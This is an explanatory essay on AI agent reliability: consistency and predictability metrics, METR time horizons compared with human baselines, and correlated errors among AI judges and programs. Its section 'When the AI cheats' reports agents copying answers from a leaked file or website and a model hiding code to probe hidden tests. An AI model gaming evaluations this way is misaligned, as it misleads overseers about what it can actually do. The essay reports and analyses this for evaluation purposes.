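*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agent reliability so far, and half of its evidence comes from the 26 sound tasks in τ-bench. The researchers argue that an average success rate leaves out most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, all scored from 0 to 1. The final version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, up from 14 models in the first version.

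The other half of the evidence is 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files. The researchers ran tasks repeatedly, reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. A separate model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the results for two generations of OpenAI models:

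| Dimension | What its metrics cover | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and the same cost | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded requests | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a score that combines the two | 0.69 | 0.84 |
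| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| *Average success rate* | | *60.3%* | *79.5%* |

GPT-5.5 averages 79.5%, almost the same as the two imaginary agents. The published figures match 62 successes in 78 attempts, with mixed results on five tasks. That would mean three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five runs. GPT-5.5 would then have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time (69% or 73%) and 23 or 24 at least once (88% or 92%). The variable agent would score 51% and 99% on these measures, and the fixed agent 80% on both. So GPT-5.5 is between the two, though 26 tasks are too few to place it precisely.

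The metric closest to this comparison is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed share of successful runs on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Given enough runs, the fixed agent scores 1 and the variable agent scores 0.36. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from ability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 17% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

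The first version of this metric mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded half the time. *New Paper*, a post about that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The team corrected the formula after readers pointed out the error, and the tracker now shows scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged across the two benchmarks.

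The study found that accuracy has improved quickly and reliability only slightly, and this main conclusion held after the correction. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded 19 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. On GAIA, which is less structured, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of only 0.61 and an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

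Agents handled broken tools well but reworded requests less well. For many models, rephrasing a request in a way that a human colleague would hardly notice lowered accuracy considerably, especially on GAIA. An evaluator who uses only one wording for each task would miss these failures.

Newer models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not always better at telling which attempts have failed. The researchers measured the second ability by picking one success and one failure at random and checking how often the agent had been more confident about the success. On τ-bench, this happened 57% of the time for GPT-5.2, barely better than chance, and 72% of the time for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, several recent models did no better than older ones. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs an agent that can tell which attempts have failed more than it needs an accurate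 overall estimate.

However, the predictability score depends partly on accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, so an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its success rate. Such an agent would have scored 0.60 with GPT-5.2's results and 0.80 with GPT-5.5's. Most of the improvement from 0.69 to 0.84 could therefore come from getting more tasks right. This makes the progress in reliability look even smaller, which supports the study's conclusion.

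The size of the gap between reliability and accuracy is harder to judge, because the two scales aren't comparable. The tracker's overall reliability score, an average of every dimension except safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69, which leaves little room for the score to rise. Rabanser and colleagues admit that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They also admit that reliability would be perfect in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

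The overall score excludes safety because an average can hide rare disasters. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 for safety on τ-bench even though it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases. Those breaches had an average severity of 0.6, and 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96. For an airline, that rate would mean breaking a rule with about one customer in sixteen. The most common breaches across all models involved charging or refunding the wrong amount.

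### When the AI cheats

All these measures depend on the evaluator recognising a success. While checking their set-up for GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that agents had access to a file containing the correct answers, and that in many cases an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted them. They closed both routes for the final version, but an evaluator who misses such behaviour will count every copied answer as a success, and the agent will look reliable.

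The effect can be enormous. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

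| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an AI tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% (4/6) if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating had the largest effect where METR had the least data. Discarding the attempts with cheating left no results for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

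For someone who wants the work done, cheating is a failure, because a program that passes the tests by reading the answers won't work on anything else. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is therefore the right one for measuring reliability. It may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Discarding those attempts probably overstates ability, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve, and removing those leaves an easier test.

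METR's rule also works only when METR notices the cheating, and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

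## Comparing AI and human reliability as tasks get longer

People also fail more often as tasks get longer. A curve fitted to the results of the professionals who served as METR's human baseline puts their success rate at about two in three on half-hour tasks and about one in five on sixteen-hour tasks. If METR scored them the way it scores a model, their 50% time horizon would be shorter than GPT-5's.

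Estimates of this human time horizon range from about 60 to 98 minutes. A METR researcher put it at around an hour when the original paper came out, while Kwa and colleagues give about an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gets 98 minutes from METR's fitted curve for people. The last two figures are close enough to be the same estimate, and the first may come from an earlier version of the data. The human curve is also so flat that a difference of seven percentage points in success rate is enough to explain the whole range. On the curve in the LessWrong post, people succeed 57% of the time at 60 minutes and 50% at 98.

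Kwa and colleagues had expected a figure closer to eight hours, the longest METR paid anyone to work on a task. They attribute the low figure mainly to the pay scheme, which rewarded people for abandoning hard tasks, and they warn against comparing the figure directly with a model's.

### Where the curves cross

The LessWrong post argues that even these imperfect results are a better standard than a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%, which isn't based on what people achieve. It proposes finding the crossing point, the task length at which the AI stops being more reliable than the human baseline.

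METR's logistic curve becomes a straight line if success is measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and task length in doublings:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the task length in minutes, *a* is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and *b* is the change with each doubling of length, which is negative. If *a* and *b* describe the AI and *A* and *B* describe people, the two lines meet at

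*t* = 2^((*A* − *a*)/(*b* − *B*))

For people, *A* is 2.55 and *B* is about −0.385. For GPT-5, *a* is 4.1 and *b* is about −0.577. The exponent is therefore (2.55 − 4.1)/(−0.577 + 0.385) ≈ 8.07, so the crossing point is 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours.

| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 66% | 78% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 57% |
| 137 minutes | 45% | 50% |
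| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

GPT-5 succeeds more often than humans on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and humans eventually overtake it. Time horizons alone don't show this, because GPT-5 has the longer horizon at both 50% success (137 minutes against 98) and 80% (about 25 minutes against 8). At the task length where the two success rates cross, neither GPT-5 nor humans can be trusted with the work, since both fail almost two times in three.

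The crossing point is also hard to locate. From 98 minutes to 16 hours, the two curves are never more than about seven percentage points apart, so a small error in either one moves the crossing point a long way. If people succeeded about five points more often in the middle of the range, the crossing point would fall from 269 minutes to about 130. METR had few tasks to rule out such an error. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original suite with estimated lengths between one and four hours.

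### A crossing point of 444 billion minutes

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 came out when the LessWrong post was nearly finished. The model had a higher success rate than people on short tasks, and its success fell almost as slowly as theirs, with log-odds dropping by about 0.40 for each doubling of task length, compared with 0.38 for people. The formula put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. At that length, both curves give a success rate of about four in a million.

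The post warns against taking this number literally. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which was only about 0.02. A difference of 0.03 would have put the crossing point at about 53 million minutes, or a century, and a difference of 0.05 would have put it at about 720 hours. METR's data can't determine the slopes nearly that precisely.

A commenter objected that Claude's long horizon probably came from surprisingly poor results on much shorter tasks. This is a fair description of the fitted curves. On one-minute tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's curve gives about 97% success and GPT-5's gives 98%, and a lower start makes a curve flatter. The author replied that Claude still beat the baseliners on the shortest tasks and stayed ahead of them over a much wider range of task lengths than earlier models had.

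The author also tested a baseline in which better-motivated people succeeded on half of all sixteen-hour tasks instead of 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point then fell to 36 minutes. The next table compares the two baselines. The GPT-5 figure in the last column and both figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from applying the same formula to METR's published horizons.

| Model | Crossing point with METR's baseliners | Crossing point if people reach 50% at 16 hours |
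|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5 hours | 29 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 7.3 hours | 39 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 36 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 280 hours | 16 hours |

The middle column ranks Claude Mythos Preview far below Claude Opus 4.5, even though Mythos Preview's fitted curve is higher at every task length up to about 90 hours. Its curve is steeper, so it meets the human curve sooner. This measure isn't suitable for tracking progress, because it can give the better model a much worse score. The 280 hours is also only a rough figure, because METR measured Mythos Preview on the newer suite, while the human curve and the other models' results come from the older one.

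The last column looks more sensible. Mythos Preview's 16 hours follows directly from the setup, because the model and the imagined people both succeed half the time at that length. But in this baseline people still fail 7% of one-minute tasks, because the author changed only the slope of the human curve. Careful people would presumably do better on short tasks too. If they succeeded on 98% of one-minute tasks and 50% of sixteen-hour tasks, they would outperform Claude Opus 4.5 at every length above a minute, and the curves would never cross in the range that METR tests.

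Evaluators would do better to publish the AI and human success rates at each task length they test, with error bars. Readers could then see where the AI is clearly ahead, where people are, and where the difference is too uncertain to tell.

### Projecting when AI overtakes people

For models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extends both trends and projects that the crossing point will reach one month by December 2026 and the 50% horizon will do so by November 2030.

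These dates appear to assume a calendar month of 43,200 minutes, but Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, or 10,020 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's crossing point was 440 minutes in November 2025, and reaching a calendar month from there takes about 6.6 doublings. At 1.9 months per doubling, that gives December 2026, the date in the post. A working month takes two fewer doublings, which would bring the date forward to about August 2026. The same correction would move the date for the 50% horizon to about September 2029 and reduce the gap between the two projections from four years to three.

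The post also puts the human success rate on one-month tasks at about 3%, and its author asks why a "human-level" AI should then have to reach 50% or 80%. This figure seems to use a calendar month too. At 167 working hours, the human curve gives about 7%. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, because 7% is still far below both thresholds.

If the crossing point doubled steadily, it would always be finite, so AI would never overtake people at every length. The author therefore also fitted a hyperbola, *H* = *K*/(*T* − *d*)^*m*, in which the crossing point *H* becomes infinite as the date *d* approaches *T*. The values of *K*, *T* and *m* come from the data. One reason to expect this shape is that an AI that starts ahead of people will stay ahead at every length if its success rate falls no faster than theirs. This is a much weaker condition than the one for an infinite 50% horizon, which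 requires that longer tasks stop being harder for the AI at all.

The projected date for overtaking people at every length depends surprisingly little on how good the people are:

| Assumed human success at 16 hours | Projected date |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's baseliners) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

The statistical evidence for the hyperbola is mixed. The author compared it with an exponential curve using Akaike weights, which reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. The hyperbola got a weight of 0.99 to the exponential's 0.01 for the crossing point, but 0.45 to 0.55 for the 50% horizon. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their results were unreliable, and admits that the weights depend heavily on which models are included. Using models released up to March 2025, METR found that a hyperbola fitted its 50% horizons much worse than an exponential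 did.

Projecting the slopes instead of the crossing points puts the date at about 2029. The author considers this estimate less reliable because the slopes are noisy, with time explaining only about 30% of their variation among OpenAI's models. But if the slopes are too noisy to project, they are also a weak basis for expecting the crossing point to become infinite in 2026.

The same commenter expected exponential growth until the last few doublings and doubted that the slopes had any consistent trend. As evidence, the commenter listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for OpenAI's models. This ratio should rise as the curve flattens. It was 3.49 for GPT-3.5 and 5.54 for the first GPT-4, but only 5.36 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more than two years later. The author replied that the trend for OpenAI's models was statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04), and that the trend across all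 companies became significant once Claude Opus 4.5 was included.

Results from Claude Mythos Preview have since strengthened the commenter's case. Its ratio is about four, lower than GPT-4's, so its success rate falls more steeply with task length than that of models three years older. It improved on those models by doing much better on short tasks, which the argument for a hyperbola doesn't require.

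AI seems to have overtaken METR's baseliners earlier than projected on the task lengths METR can measure. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's fitted curve was above theirs throughout that range. Nobody can check whether an AI is ahead at every length, because METR has no human results for tasks that take weeks or months.

### How reliable are people?

The 7% figure for one-month tasks comes from extending the baseliners' curve, but METR paid for only eight hours of work, and few people can finish a sixteen-hour task in that time. The figure therefore describes people who stop working on a month-long project after a day, not people who have a month to finish it.

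The commenter made a similar point by asking whether a person's 50% chance of finishing a year-long task meant that they couldn't do it even in ten years. The post's author answered that it depends on what makes the task long. People can be very reliable at a long job made up of many routine steps, but a long task could also be proving a difficult theorem, which many able people would never manage. METR's existing tasks don't show which kind its month-long tasks would resemble.

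In a January note, METR (2026) calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of its tasks were self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so it couldn't tell from its results which of these a three-year horizon would mean.

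The case for much higher human reliability comes from everyday life. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a LessWrong post from 2022, starts from the fact that Americans drive about 100 million miles for every traffic death. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only about one decision in ten billion is fatal. The post makes similar rough estimates for other work:

| Activity | Deaths or fatal crashes | Assumed chances to cause one | Implied failure rate |
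|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Commercial flying | A handful of crashes in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | About 1 in a billion |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |

The assumed number of chances is a guess, but leaving it out doesn't change the comparison much. At 50 miles an hour, drivers could cover a million miles in 20,000 hours, or ten working years, with about a 99% chance that nobody died. On METR's tasks, the baseliners' success rate has already fallen to 80% at a task length of eight minutes.

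However, these figures measure very different kinds of failure. A driver who misses a turn, brakes late and arrives twenty minutes behind schedule still counts as a success, while a programmer whose code fails one hidden test counts as a failure. Several readers of the 2022 post objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but usually have time to notice and correct it.

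Other readers pointed out that engineers have spent decades designing roads, cars and operating theatres around the mistakes people make. Surgery used to be much deadlier, and it didn't become safer just because surgeons concentrated harder. There is also a selection effect, because society allows people to do dangerous things routinely only if they can do them without many deaths.

One reply was that it doesn't matter whether the reliability comes from the person or the system, because people are still the safer choice if they can use the procedures and safeguards and an AI can't. That is right for deciding who should drive or perform surgery. It doesn't help much with METR's tasks, which are new to the people attempting them and come with no such safeguards. People's reliability at routine work, such as common operations, is a poor guide to how often an engineer will find an unfamiliar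 bug.

Requiring a fixed success rate of 80% or 99% from an AI may therefore demand more than people achieve on this kind of work. Even 50% can be too high when there is a time limit. Lifland and Jurkovic note that a team with the same skills as the baseliners would succeed somewhat less than half the time if it had to finish within the recorded times. For example, if five people try a task, three might finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes while two give up. METR would record the task as 60 minutes long, the geometric mean of the three successful times, but only two of the five people finished within an hour.

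So METR's baseline results probably understate what people can do, and traffic death figures greatly overstate it. To find out how often capable people succeed, evaluators should recruit experts in each field, give them ample time, and pay them to keep testing their work until they are confident it is right. Evaluators should give the AI the same instruction, since it may also stop too early by default. If the experts still fail a task often, evaluators should check the task for mistakes before blaming the experts.

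The result would show the upper limit of human performance rather than how people ordinarily work, since they often stop before they are certain. But it would show whether people can meet an 80% or 99% bar. An employer may need a 99% success rate whatever people achieve, and the crossing-point proposal accepts that fixed success rates suit that purpose. However, these rates don't show whether an AI is as reliable as a person.

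### Why a superhuman AI could have a finite time horizon

Kwa and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. If an AI succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task that human experts can complete, no such task is long enough to bring its success rate below 50%. The time horizon would therefore have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such an AI arrived. METR called this a good argument in its January note. An infinite horizon would mean only that the time a task takes people no longer limits the AI, not that the AI's ability is unlimited.

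But an AI can be better than people at every task length without meeting this condition. Lifland and Jurkovic point out that METR grades an AI on how often it succeeds, not on whether it succeeds more often than people. If the AI's success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, it will eventually drop below 50%, even if people's success rate is lower.

Suppose an AI's odds of success are always four times those of METR's baseliners. On tasks where the baseliners succeed half the time, their odds are 1 to 1, so the AI's odds are 4 to 1 and it succeeds 80% of the time.

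| Task length | People | AI with four times the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 57% | 84% |
| 98 minutes | 50% | 80% |
| 20 hours | 20% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 23% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 2% | 7% |

This AI is more reliable than people at every task length, so the two curves never cross. Yet its 80% horizon is 98 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 20 hours. A forecaster waiting for a 50% horizon of one month would conclude it was still several doublings short of human level.

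Kwa and colleagues' conclusion follows from their premise, but the premise requires an AI to do much more than outperform people. METR counts a task as possible if at least one person has completed it, even if many others tried and failed. An AI that succeeds at least half the time on every such task, however long, would be far more reliable than the people in the table.

Whether a merely human-level AI would have an infinite horizon depends on how often people succeed at long tasks when they have enough time. If experts finish at least half of projects of any length, an AI that matches them will have an infinite 50% horizon. If the experts' success rate keeps falling towards zero as projects get longer, an AI can match or beat them and still have a finite horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic think the horizon could become extremely long even if it never becomes infinite, which would still give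 some support to faster-than-exponential growth. They are unsure how much this implies about the shorter horizons that their forecast depends on.

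## Checking whether AI failures are shared and human errors independent

Two workforces can have the same success rate at every task length even if members of one fail on different jobs and members of the other all fail on the same job. Correlation between failures doesn't change the average score, but it does change how much a vote, a retry or a second opinion can help, and how bad the worst day can be.

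### A thousand workers and a thousand copies

Suppose a thousand people each process one insurance claim a day and get 1% of claims wrong, independently of each other. They make an average of 10 errors a day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3. The insurer replaces them with a thousand copies of an AI that has the same 1% error rate, but the copies all make their errors on the same days. The expected number of errors is still 10 a day, but the copies make none on 99 days out of 100 and a thousand on the remaining day.

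Most workforces are somewhere in between. If the errors of any two workers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the daily total is 1 + 999ρ times what it would be for independent workers:

| Correlation between any two workers | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 between two colleagues, but across a thousand of them it triples the variation from day to day.

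An insurer has little reason to care whether errors are shared if it pays the same amount to correct each one and can absorb the cost of a bad day, because the total cost is the same in the long run. The difference matters if its staff can correct only 20 errors a day. Independent workers exceed that limit on fewer than two days in a thousand, usually by one or two errors. The AI copies exceed it on one day in a hundred, and each time leave 980 errors uncorrected.

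The copies do better when a single error makes the whole result fail. If the thousand jobs are parts of a program that works only when every part is right, independent workers will almost never produce a working program (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004), while the copies will produce one 99% of the time.

### How many judges a panel is worth

If human workers and an AI model each get 1 claim in 100 wrong, two workers who err independently will both get the same claim wrong once in 10,000 claims. Two copies of the model fail on the same claims, so both will be wrong once in 100 and the second copy won't catch any of the first one's errors. Shared errors also affect panels of AI models, which developers increasingly use to grade other models' answers.

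Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of one judge's error. For *m* independent judges it would be 1/*m* times as large. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent judges. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

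The formula describes averages and doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. If they instead all give the same judgment on half the items and judge independently on the other half, ρ is 0.5, the nine count as 1.8 independent judges, and the majority is right about 89% of the time. Other patterns with the same ρ would give different results, so an evaluator should also measure the accuracy of the vote.

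In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

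| | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | about 94% |
| All nine right | 29% | about 3% |

Rewording the question or reversing the label order barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it slightly, to 1.9.

Other panels have done only slightly better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges count as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their training seed (the random starting point) had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best judge alone.

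Copies of one model can be much more alike than that. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty copies counted as 1.1 independent answers. Errors in answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty different models would count as 1.65 independent answers.

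On any single question, the copies varied independently, but around the same wrong value. If the true figure is 1,000 and a model's estimates centre on 20,000, averaging thirty of them produces a very stable estimate of 20,000. Teams of thirty reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas they would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if their estimates had been centred on the true value. Three rounds of debate brought the copies' answers much closer together but hardly any closer to the truth.

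### Same question, same wrong answer

If judges fail on the same question but give different wrong answers, a vote can often still produce the right one. Suppose four of ten judges choose the right option and the other six split evenly between three wrong ones. The right option wins with four votes, against two for each wrong one. If all six choose the same wrong option, the right one loses by six votes to four.

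Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. If each had picked at random between the two wrong labels, all nine would have matched only once in 256 times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors on a much larger scale, using the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

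Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. A well-written wrong answer fools people as well as models, so part of the agreement above that baseline may have nothing to do with AI. But the agreement between a few pairs of models is hard to explain that way. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

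Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. On Helm, having the same developer raised agreement by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than five. One possible reason is that strong models get only the trickiest questions wrong, which tend to have a tempting wrong option. This is a problem for anyone choosing a panel, because the most accurate models are the obvious ones to include.

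In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), Bradley compared 37 models on about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Shared errors have also persisted in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best model scored 0.905, and a vote of all 15 scored 0.843.

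Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on the alternative. The average model scored about 0.75, and the vote beat a model picked at random by ten points. The vote lost to the best model partly because weaker models could outvote it, which can happen even when errors are independent. But the main reason was that the models' errors were correlated. If fifteen models with that average score had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

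At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively "know" the answers. This is very weak evidence, because each question had four options, and at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right on about 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). A combined score on a multiple-choice test is informative only if it is well above what guessing would produce.

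### People who never met and failed together

Comparisons between people and AI often assume that human errors are independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This works as well as they hoped only if the programs fail on different inputs.

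Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. The programs were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

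But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more of the 27 programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with 127 expected if their errors were independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

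| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected from independent errors | 127 | 115 |

The students' programs shared about ten times as many failures as expected by chance, and the AI programs nearly four times as many. But one AI program lowers the second ratio. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, so it would often have overlapped with them by chance. Without it, the expected number falls to roughly 30, while the other programs still shared at least 419 failures, about fourteen times as many. The AI programs therefore weren't clearly more independent than the students'.

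Most of the AI programs' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that covers the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' tools. According to Ron and colleagues, the students' shared faults had also been mainly in geometric calculations.

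People who work separately from the same specification can still make the same mistakes, because they have taken similar courses and used similar textbooks, and because some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent shared failures. The results of the FrontierMath competition are also consistent with shared failures. Its eight teams together solved 35% of the problems, but would have been expected to solve 81% if their failures had been independent.

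Human errors aren't independent, but they could still be less correlated than AI errors. Kohli compared the two on the same items. On three sets of sentence problems, panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. By the effective-number formula, these figures imply error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 for the people and 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges.

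That gap is probably too large. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the hundred collected for each item, rather than following the same ten people across items. This removes any correlation between particular people, such as two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way. The scoring also favours the humans, because it treats the answer most annotators gave as correct. If 70 of the 100 annotators made the same mistake, their answer counted as correct, and an AI judge that avoided the mistake was marked wrong.

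In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) makes a similar comparison for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

The way error is measured also inflates the correlation. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who say 50% every time are therefore off by the same amount on every question, and their errors correlate perfectly even though they share no false belief. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from the events being hard to predict, and careful people forecasting the same events would have shown that part too.

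The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that human errors are independent. It gives some support to the weaker claim that people's errors are less correlated than those of AI models. But nobody has yet shown this by having the same people and models answer a large set of questions whose right answers don't depend on the people or the models.

### Hard items and faulty answer keys

Sorting items by difficulty explained much of the overlap between the FrontierMath teams, and it also works for a pair of programs. Suppose one program fails 20 of 100 tests, another fails 10, and 8 of those failures are shared. If the failures were independent, the expected number shared would be 20 × 10/100 = 2, so 8 is far more than chance would normally produce.

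Now suppose 25 of the tests use awkward inputs, and both programs failed only on those. If failures within the 25 are independent, the expected number of shared failures is 20 × 10/25 = 8, which is the number observed. Knowing which tests are hard is therefore enough to explain the overlap.

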